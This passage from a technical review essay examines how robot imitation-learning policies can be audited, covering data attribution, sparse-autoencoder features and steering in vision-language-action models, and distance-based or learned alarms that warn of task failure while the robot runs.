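One way to find the scores is to train many policies on random subsets of the training data and fit a regression to the results. This is simple but takes a lot of compute. The other way is to differentiate through the training process to compute how the final result depends on each example's weight.

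Dass and colleagues measure a policy's performance by its error on a few held-out demonstrations, because running a robot after every training run would be impractical. They acknowledge that this error is often a noisy predictor of success, as the door-opening study also found. To test the measure in a simulated pick-and-place task, they selected the best 10% of a mixed dataset once by held-out error and once by actual rollouts. Selecting by held-out error led to only slightly lower success, and policies trained on the selected data succeeded about seven times as often as a policy trained on the whole dataset.

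That test supports the substitution for choosing data, but an auditor investigating one action needs finer detail. Dass and colleagues found that scores for individual examples were noisy because training uses each example only a few times, so they score groups instead, such as parts of a recording or all the recordings of a task. Larger groups give steadier scores, but the auditor learns less about which recording mattered.

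Adding up scores also ignores how recordings interact. In the three-frame example, the effect of deleting frames together differed from the sum of their separate effects, even for a policy with a simple formula. Agia and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their method and expect it to matter most when the selected set is large.

### Reading and steering internal features

Data attribution connects an action to recordings but does not explain what the network detected in the scene. For that, researchers examine the network's internal state, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) distinguishes two properties an auditor should test for. A feature, such as the arm's speed or the choice of object, is observable if a simple function of the internal state recovers it. It is controllable if changing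 the internal state can move the behaviour to a chosen value. A feature may be observable without affecting the action.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) looked for meaning in single neurons. Each neuron in certain layers adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's internal state, and the researchers compared that list with the model's vocabulary to find the words the neuron promotes most. A neuron whose top words include "mouse", "keyboard" and "keys" is easy to label. They found that many of these word patterns remained after a model was trained to output robot actions. They then grouped neurons by themes such as "fast", "slow" and "up", and held the neurons in a group at a fixed value while the policy ran.

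In simulation, "fast" neurons produced movements about 28% larger on average than "slow" neurons did. On a real arm, "low" neurons led to the lowest paths in ten rollouts, but "high" neurons changed little. In the speed test, "slow" neurons had a clear effect and "fast" neurons had almost none. The robot always carried out the unaltered action in that test, and the researchers only recorded what the altered policy would have commanded, so it is unknown whether the robot could have finished the task at the slower speed.

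Häon and colleagues also found that a neuron's meaning can change between models, tasks and moments. A neuron associated with "up" in one context may mean something else in another, so an auditor who labels the neurons cannot rely on those labels after further training.

Many later studies use sparse autoencoders, which break the internal state h into a small number of active features:

h ≈ b + Σ αᵢuᵢ.

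Each uᵢ is a fixed direction that represents one feature, αᵢ is how active that feature is, and most αᵢ are zero. Training finds the directions without labels, and someone then has to work out what each feature means.

A feature that becomes active whenever the gripper is about to close may help an auditor understand new runs, but one that responds to only a single recording is little help with any other. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) divides features on this basis into memorised ones, general ones that describe the present moment, and general ones that carry information about what comes next. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier study by Swann and colleagues classed at most one feature in ten as general, and fewer than one in 200 in the OpenVLA policy.

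Ahmed and colleagues attribute that result partly to Swann and colleagues' method, which averaged each frame's internal state into a single list of numbers before analysing it. Ahmed and colleagues kept the parts of each state separate and chose names for features from a fixed set of concepts, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next". A name counted only if the concept was true at least 90% of the time that the feature was active in new runs. Many names passed, including on a task that was not used to choose them. On OpenVLA, the same procedure found no valid names for single neurons or random directions.

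They also held named features at a high value while OpenVLA controlled a simulated arm. For 12 of 14 movement concepts, the share of steps in the named direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%. With π0.5, however, the arm moved the opposite way. When the researchers activated a feature that was normally active before movements in one direction, the share of such movements fell to 6%, compared with 48% when they activated random features. An engineer could therefore have used the feature's name to predict the arm's movement, but not to steer it.

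Accurate feature names did not lead to accurate diagnoses either. Ahmed and colleagues had a language model write a short explanation of each failure from the record of active features. For OpenVLA, 85–89% of the language model's answers about grasping, holding, placing and movement agreed with that record. But the language model identified the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases, about as often as a simple rule that used the same record. On a real robot that had to put a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot, the language model was right about 3 of the 8 failures that the researchers could score. Features for holding the lid sometimes became active briefly even though the hand had never grasped it.

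A set of features can also leave out information the policy needs for control, even when it reproduces the internal state closely. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) replaced part of π0.5's internal state with its reconstruction from a sparse autoencoder. When the autoencoder was applied to an average over the 50 parts of the planned movement, it captured more than 95% of the variation, but the policy's success rate fell from about 90% to 3%. The averaging had removed the differences between approaching an object, handling it and finishing. Before relying on a set of features, an auditor should therefore put the reconstruction back into the policy and check that the robot still works.

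Grant and colleagues also ran a more drastic version of the state-replacement experiments on π0.5. They recorded the internal state of the network that generates movements during one task, then inserted it at every step of another. By their measure, the arm followed the first task's path 99.6% of the time. On a real arm, they moved the original object 10–15 cm. The arm still went to the old position in all 50 rollouts and closed on another block or on nothing.

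They interpret this as evidence that the policy ties its movements to fixed coordinates. The evidence is weaker than it appears from the percentages, because the inserted state came from a run with the object in its old position, so an arm driven by that state has little information about the new one. Without the inserted state, π0.5 usually followed an object that Chen and colleagues had moved by a similar distance, so its movements are normally less tied to fixed coordinates.

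Some quantities may not fit a single direction. A gripper's position has three coordinates, and an ordinary sparse autoencoder may split it across many features that each cover a small region. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) groups several numbers into one feature instead. In one test, two objects stood at opposite ends of a table and the instruction named one of them. The researchers edited features to redirect the first predicted movement to the other object.

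Changing a single grouped feature in a late layer reproduced 99.7% of the effect of replacing the layer's internal state, and changing a single ordinary feature reproduced 98.2%. In an earlier layer that handles the image, about 20 grouped features reproduced 85% of the effect and about 36 ordinary ones reproduced 97%. Each grouped feature contains three numbers, so the ordinary features did better with fewer numbers. Either method appears to make the target's location easy to find late in the network, which could help an auditor see where the arm is about to go.

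The same study traces a feature associated with recovering from failed attempts to fewer than 1.4% of the tokens (small units of data) used for fine-tuning. It reports that excluding those tokens from training was enough to remove the recovery behaviour. This is the closest counterpart here to deleting frames from a retrieval memory, because it tests the trace by removing the data. However, it requires another training run and concerns a general habit rather than a single action.

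### Whether examples help people

The case for retrieval as an auditable method resembles Cynthia Rudin's argument in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argued that a separate explanation of a complicated model must sometimes be wrong about it, since an explanation that was always right could replace the model. She concluded that when mistakes could do serious harm, people should use models whose own calculations they can follow. She also disputed the common belief that such models have to be less accurate.

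Part of a retrieval policy meets her standard. VINN's list of neighbours and weights is the calculation that turns an embedding into an action, whereas an influence score is a separate estimate that may be wrong. But the encoder that produces the embedding is the kind of model she objected to. The robot results give mixed support to her claim about accuracy. In simulation, RE4 with a general pose estimator performed about as well as a diffusion policy, but plain lookup did worse.

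An example can also persuade an auditor without explaining the action. Suppose the current image and the nearest frame both show a red mug with its handle on the left. The auditor may conclude that the policy matched the handle's position, when the encoder had responded mainly to the colour. The list is accurate, because the frame did determine the action, but the auditor would still wrongly predict what the policy does with a red mug whose handle is on the right.

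Studies with people suggest that this is a practical problem, although most concern image classification. *The Effectiveness of Feature Attribution Methods and Its Correlation with Automatic Evaluation Scores* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) reports an experiment in which 320 lay people and 11 experts worked with a classifier on images of everyday objects and dog breeds. Some saw heat maps of the image regions that had influenced the classifier, and others saw the nearest training images. Overall, the heat maps were no more helpful than the nearest images. On the dog breeds, people with heat maps did worse than the classifier alone.

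Nearest images therefore compare well with a popular alternative, but people may still trust them too much. In *HIVE* (2022), Kim, Meister and colleagues tested several kinds of visual explanation in studies with nearly 1,000 participants, including explanations that compare an image with parts of training images. The explanations led participants to trust even wrong predictions, and did not help them enough to tell right predictions from wrong ones.

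In *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes* (2023), Kenny, Tucker and Shah got a more encouraging result with agents that choose actions. Their agent based its decisions on similarity to examples that people had chosen for their clear meaning. Participants' trust matched the agent's ability better than with standard explanations or none, and they did better at their task. A retrieval policy's neighbours are instead whichever frames the encoder places closest, and nobody selects them for clarity.

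An auditor of a robot has to anticipate a series of movements that change the scene, whereas judging a label takes one decision about one image. Chawla and Shome measured how often RE4 succeeded and how well it coped with changes, but not whether people could predict its actions, so their claim that it is interpretable rests on its design. A direct test would show one group the current image with the retrieved frames and their weights, and another group the image alone. Both groups would predict what the robot will do after someone turns the mug or repaints the wall, and the researchers would then run the robot to check the predictions. The test should include plenty of scenes where the policy fails, because a convincing retrieved frame could do the most harm there.

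## Distance from the demonstrations as a warning of failure

An audit before deployment can't cover every scene a robot will meet, so an engineer may also want an alarm that works while the robot runs. The simplest alarm measures the distance from the current observation to the nearest demonstration. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the robot stops or hands control to a person. A retrieval policy already computes this distance to choose its action, so the alarm adds almost no computation. The policy needs the alarm because the action it averages from demonstrations can stay the same however strange the camera image becomes.

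Stopping can be unsafe. A hopping robot that stops may fall over, and if an arm freezes while pouring, the liquid keeps flowing. The engineer therefore has to choose a threshold and also a fallback for each task.

### A lookup policy with a built-in alarm

After finding that a diffusion policy replayed its cup-grasping demonstrations, He and colleagues built an explicit lookup policy to do the same job. Their Action Lookup Table stores an embedding of every recorded frame. The encoder combines the images from a fixed camera and a wrist camera with the gripper's pose. It is trained by contrastive learning to give matching embeddings to altered versions of the same frame, as VINN's encoder does, but also to place different frames far apart.

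The policy compares embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings are identical. At run time, it finds the stored frame most similar to the current one and follows the recorded actions from that point. If their similarity is below a threshold, the robot carries out a safe fallback instead. Because all the embeddings have length one, a similarity s corresponds to a distance of √(2 − 2s), so a threshold of 0.9 is a distance limit of 0.45 and a threshold of 0.75 is a limit of 0.71.

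The lookup took about 0.009 seconds and needed 45.5 MB of memory, compared with 2.65 seconds and 5.3 GB for the diffusion policy. Both policies succeeded every time when the cup was in its demonstrated positions. However, the task had only 30 demonstrations, and He and colleagues did not test larger datasets, which would make the lookup table grow while the network stayed the same size.

They also tried a nearest-neighbour search that compared images pixel by pixel. It retrieved the correct demonstration every time but completed the task in only 63.3% of trials, which matches 19 of the 30 positions. They do not explain the gap. Slowness probably wasn't the cause, since the search took 0.09 seconds and the much slower diffusion policy never failed. The search may have found the right demonstration but the wrong moment in it, which would make the gripper close too early or too late.

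The researchers tested the alarm on the same seven altered scenes they used to test the diffusion policy. The scenes had extra objects, different lighting or an animal picture in place of the fixed camera's view. The table shows whether each policy chose the correct demonstration or raised the alarm.

| Policy | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel search | Right | Right | Right | Right | Wrong | Right | Right |
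| Diffusion policy | Right | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Lookup table with pose, threshold 0.9 | Right | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm | Right |
| Lookup table without pose, threshold 0.9 | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| Lookup table without pose, threshold 0.75 | Right | Right | Right | Right | Right | Alarm | Alarm |

At a threshold of 0.9, the version without pose raised the alarm in five scenes where it acted correctly at 0.75 (last two rows). Changing the threshold does not change which frame is nearest, so this version had also found the correct demonstration in those five scenes at 0.9.

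The version with pose raised no alarm in scene 7, even at the stricter threshold. The arm's pose was familiar although the image was not, which probably increased the overall similarity. Adding an input to the embedding can make the alarm less sensitive to the other inputs.

If an engineer had used the lookup table's alarm to supervise the diffusion policy, a threshold of 0.75 would have missed both of the policy's errors, in scenes 4 and 5, and stopped the robot in scenes 6 and 7, where the policy had chosen correctly. A threshold of 0.9 would have caught both errors, but only by stopping the robot in every altered scene. An alarm based on one policy's encoder may therefore be of little use for predicting when another policy will fail. Seven scenes are too few to estimate error rates, and He and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold needed careful tuning.

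### Setting the threshold from successful runs

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing the threshold. An engineer runs the policy until it has succeeded 100 times, records the largest distance in each successful rollout, and sets the threshold to the 96th smallest of those 100 values.

If conditions stay the same, a new successful rollout is statistically no different from the other 100. Its largest distance is equally likely to take any rank among the 101 values, and it exceeds the threshold only if it is one of the five largest. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5/101, or just under 5%. This holds for any encoder and any measure of distance, even those that don't help predict failure.

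The engineer has to use the largest distance in each rollout to set the threshold. A threshold that 5% of individual frames exceed would give many more false alarms, because a rollout of 150 frames has 150 chances to cross it. The distances must also come from runs that are not in the memory, since a stored frame is always at distance zero from itself.

The 5% is an average over possible sets of 100 calibration runs. For one particular set, the true false-alarm rate will usually lie between about 2% and 9%. With fewer than 19 successful runs, no threshold taken from them can guarantee 5%. With 12 runs, the lowest rate that can be guaranteed is 1 false alarm in 13 successful rollouts, or 7.7%, with the threshold set at the largest value.

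The calibration uses no failed runs, so it gives no information about how many failures the alarm will miss. If distance had nothing to do with failure, the alarm would go off in about 5% of failed runs and miss the other 95%, and the guarantee on false alarms would still hold. Estimating the miss rate requires collecting failed runs. Even if the alarm caught 30 out of 30 failures, the true miss rate could be almost 10%.

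Changing the stored demonstrations also changes when the robot gives a warning. If the encoder is fixed, adding a demonstration can only reduce the distance to the nearest one, so a threshold set beforehand will trigger fewer warnings. If someone adds a poor demonstration from an unusual scene, the robot may copy it in that scene without any warning.

### Harmless changes and hidden dangers

Distance can mislead in two ways. A harmless change, such as a repainted wall, may move the embedding far from every demonstration, and the robot then stops unnecessarily. More dangerously, a harmful change may leave the embedding close to the demonstrations, and the robot then continues. For example, an alarm based on camera images could not have responded when Agia and colleagues shifted the weight inside the recycling bin.

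An encoder can discard information about a danger that the camera records. Contrastive training often uses recoloured copies of an image, which teaches the encoder to ignore colour. Such an encoder may give a red button and a green button nearly the same embedding, even when the robot must press only the green one. Lowering the distance limit would not fix this, because the dangerous scene would still be closer to the demonstrations than many harmless ones.

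*Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) presents FIDeL, a monitor designed to filter out alarms caused by harmless changes. FIDeL divides the camera image into patches and compares them with the average demonstration at the most similar moment of the task. If enough patches exceed their calibrated limits, a vision-language model receives the current image, a matching demonstration frame, a map of the unusual patches and a description of the task. The model then decides whether the change threatens the task. The aim is for the robot to stop for a spilled cup but not for someone walking past in the background.

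On recordings of a soldering task, the extra check reduced false alarms but also dismissed a few real failures. It can't catch a danger that the distance alarm missed, because the vision-language model runs only after that alarm goes off.

### Alarms for policies that keep no demonstrations

An alarm based on distance does not require a retrieval policy. An engineer can let a neural network choose the actions and save embeddings of the demonstrations in a separate memory, used only to check for unfamiliar observations.

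The idea came from image classification. In 2018, Papernot and McDaniel proposed comparing a new input with its nearest training examples at each layer of a network, and trusting the prediction less if those examples had different labels. In 2022, Sun and colleagues used the distance to the k-th nearest training example, measured in a late layer, to detect unfamiliar images. Neither method was designed for a robot whose actions change what it observes next.

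*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared nine warning signals on diffusion and flow policies for robots. One signal grouped the embeddings of the demonstrations into 64 clusters and measured the distance from the current embedding to the nearest cluster centre. Another, called logpZO, used a network trained to turn familiar observations into ordinary random noise. The network's output tends to have unusually large values when an observation is unfamiliar.

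Most of the signals had a threshold that varied over the course of the task, calibrated to a target of 5% false alarms. This helps because some stages, such as a grasp that hides the object, look unusual even when the task is going well. The table shows how often each signal ranked among the three most accurate, out of 16 comparisons in simulation and 12 on a real robot.

| Signal | Top three in simulation | Top three on the robot |
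|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest cluster centre | 3 of 16 | 7 of 12 |
| logpZO | 11 of 16 | 9 of 12 |

Distance from the demonstrations was never the best signal of failure in simulation, and it was best in only one comparison on the robot. Choosing the best signal for each task gave a mean balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on the robot. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes that raise no alarm. If 5% of successes raised false alarms, a balanced accuracy of 76% would mean detecting 57% of failures. A robot that succeeds in 950 of 1,000 runs would then have about 48 false alarms and 29 correct ones. An engineer who has to pick one signal in advance can expect somewhat lower accuracy.

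In the real-robot tests, most signals lost accuracy when conditions changed and their thresholds had been calibrated only under the original conditions. In one test, two robot arms had to stand up a fallen cup and wipe up the spill with a towel. The demonstrations used white and grey towels, and Xu and colleagues substituted a green one. The flow policy still succeeded in 76% of 50 trials. On the altered tasks, some signals flagged nearly every successful run, but the researchers point out that many of these successes were slow or jerky, so some of the alarms may have been reasonable.

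Recalibrating in the new conditions helped, but it requires successful runs there, which an engineer won't have when the robot first encounters a change. The width of some of the robot thresholds was also set using as few as 12 runs, too few for a strict 5% guarantee.

Xu and colleagues noticed that their learned signals sometimes relied on simple information, such as whether the gripper was open, more than on the images. Such a signal could fail to detect that the gripper had closed correctly on the wrong object. Many alarms also came at the moment of failure, for example when a nut slipped out of the gripper. An alarm at that point can stop the robot from continuing, but it comes too late to keep a dropped glass from breaking.

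### Individual neighbours and cluster centres

Distance may have performed poorly in Xu and colleagues' comparison because it was measured to cluster centres. Sixty-four centres are a coarse summary of thousands of frames, so an ordinary frame can be far from all of them. *SAFE* (2025) included distances to both cluster centres and individual nearest neighbours in its comparison, using the internal states of vision-language-action policies. It tested OpenVLA and two versions of π0 on ten long LIBERO tasks, and another copy of π0 on a second simulated benchmark.

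The scores below are areas under the ROC curve. A score of 74 means that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher warning value than a randomly chosen successful run 74% of the time, and 50 is no better than chance. The second column gives scores on tasks left out of the monitor's training.

| Warning signal | Familiar tasks | Held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours, cosine distance | 81.3 | 73.9 |
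| Nearest neighbours, straight-line distance | 80.9 | 69.6 |
| Nearest cluster centre | 64.4 | 58.4 |
| logpZO | 79.7 | 71.0 |
| Spread of ten sampled actions | 71.3 | 70.8 |
| SAFE, a small network trained on successes and failures | 81.4 | 78.0 |

Distance to individual neighbours worked far better than distance to cluster centres and, when measured as cosine distance, slightly better than logpZO. This suggests that distance is a competitive signal of failure if the monitor keeps enough detail. On familiar tasks, distance was as good as the trained SAFE network.

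SAFE's lead on held-out tasks came mostly from the second benchmark, where it scored 84.8 to cosine distance's 71.3. On LIBERO, their average scores across the three policies tested were within a point of each other. *SAFE* argues that treating every unfamiliar situation as a failure is too strict for policies meant to attempt new tasks, which could explain why distance lost more accuracy there.

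These scores measure how well a signal ranks runs, and they can overstate how well it works as an alarm. If the signal's values for successful and failed runs followed two bell curves of equal width, an alarm with a 5% false-alarm rate would catch only about 23% of failures at a score of 74 and about 29% at a score of 78.

Rolland and colleagues also compared their distance score with logpZO, before adding the vision-language model. On their dataset of ten household and industrial tasks, distance scored 70.5 and logpZO 65.2. On the soldering task, the scores were 86.7 and 82.6. They developed the distance method, so they may have tuned it more carefully than logpZO, but the results agree with the vision-language-action comparison.

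Methods also differ in which data they store. Xu and colleagues took their cluster centres from demonstrations, while *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a version that uses successful runs of the policy itself. These runs include the policy's usual small deviations, which the human demonstrations lack, so using them should cause fewer false alarms.

### Signals other than distance from a demonstration

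A robot can fail even when every image resembles the demonstrations. If the gripper stops halfway to a cup, each new frame may match the same demonstrated moment. The monitor in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) therefore scores a window of recent observations and actions, which can show that nothing has moved.

Another signal is the distance between a policy's previous plan and newly sampled alternatives. In *SAIL*, Ranawaka Arachchige, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied robots that run faster than their demonstrations. They sampled 64 action sequences from a diffusion policy and measured the average distance from the previously planned actions to the eight nearest samples. The distance grew as the robot sped up, which showed that the old plan no longer fitted the current situation. However, this distance measures only the policy's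 consistency, and a policy can consistently choose a wrong action.

Sampling so many sequences was too slow for real-time use. Ranawaka Arachchige and colleagues replaced the original measure with tracking error, the gap between where the gripper should be and where it is, because the two measures rose together. They used tracking error to decide when the policy should stop following its previous plan. The best threshold varied between tasks.

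In *TAIL-Safe*, Ahmed and Begum (2026) combined distance with checks on whether the object is in view and whether the gripper is well placed to grasp it. Their monitor measures how far the image embedding is from the average of the demonstrations, taking their spread into account. A trained network uses all three signals to predict whether the run is heading for failure, and if so, the robot changes its action. To get examples of failure without damaging a real robot, they ran the policy about 500 times per task in a simulated copy of the scene, and about 40% of those runs failed.

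Ahmed and Begum report that the monitor classed 0.84% of unsafe cases as safe and 1.58% of safe cases as unsafe. These error rates are far lower than those of the other monitors, but they call for caution because they come from 270 rollouts that appear to be the same ones used to train part of the monitor. The paper's counts for those rollouts also include no unsafe case classed as safe, which contradicts the 0.84% figure. The warning time is unclear because the paper gives both 410 and 23 milliseconds before failure, and the shorter time is less than one control step on this robot.

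On the real robot, reported success on two tasks rose from 20–25% to 100%. Each condition had 50 trials, and 25% of 50 is 12.5, so at least one baseline figure must be wrong. That error is too small to explain the improvement, though the improvement comes from the monitor's corrections as well as its warnings.

Ahmed and Begum also tested disagreement among five copies of the policy, each trained from a different random start. Disagreement scored 52.5 on the ROC measure, barely above chance, because the copies tended to choose the same wrong action. Distance to the demonstrations is at least measured against something other than the policy's own output.

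Their monitor's predictions also became unreliable in unfamiliar conditions, when an object moved more than 5 cm or turned more than 30° from its demonstrated position, beyond the range of the simulated runs. A monitor trained on failures therefore needs its own check for unfamiliar input, such as the input's distance from the monitor's training runs.
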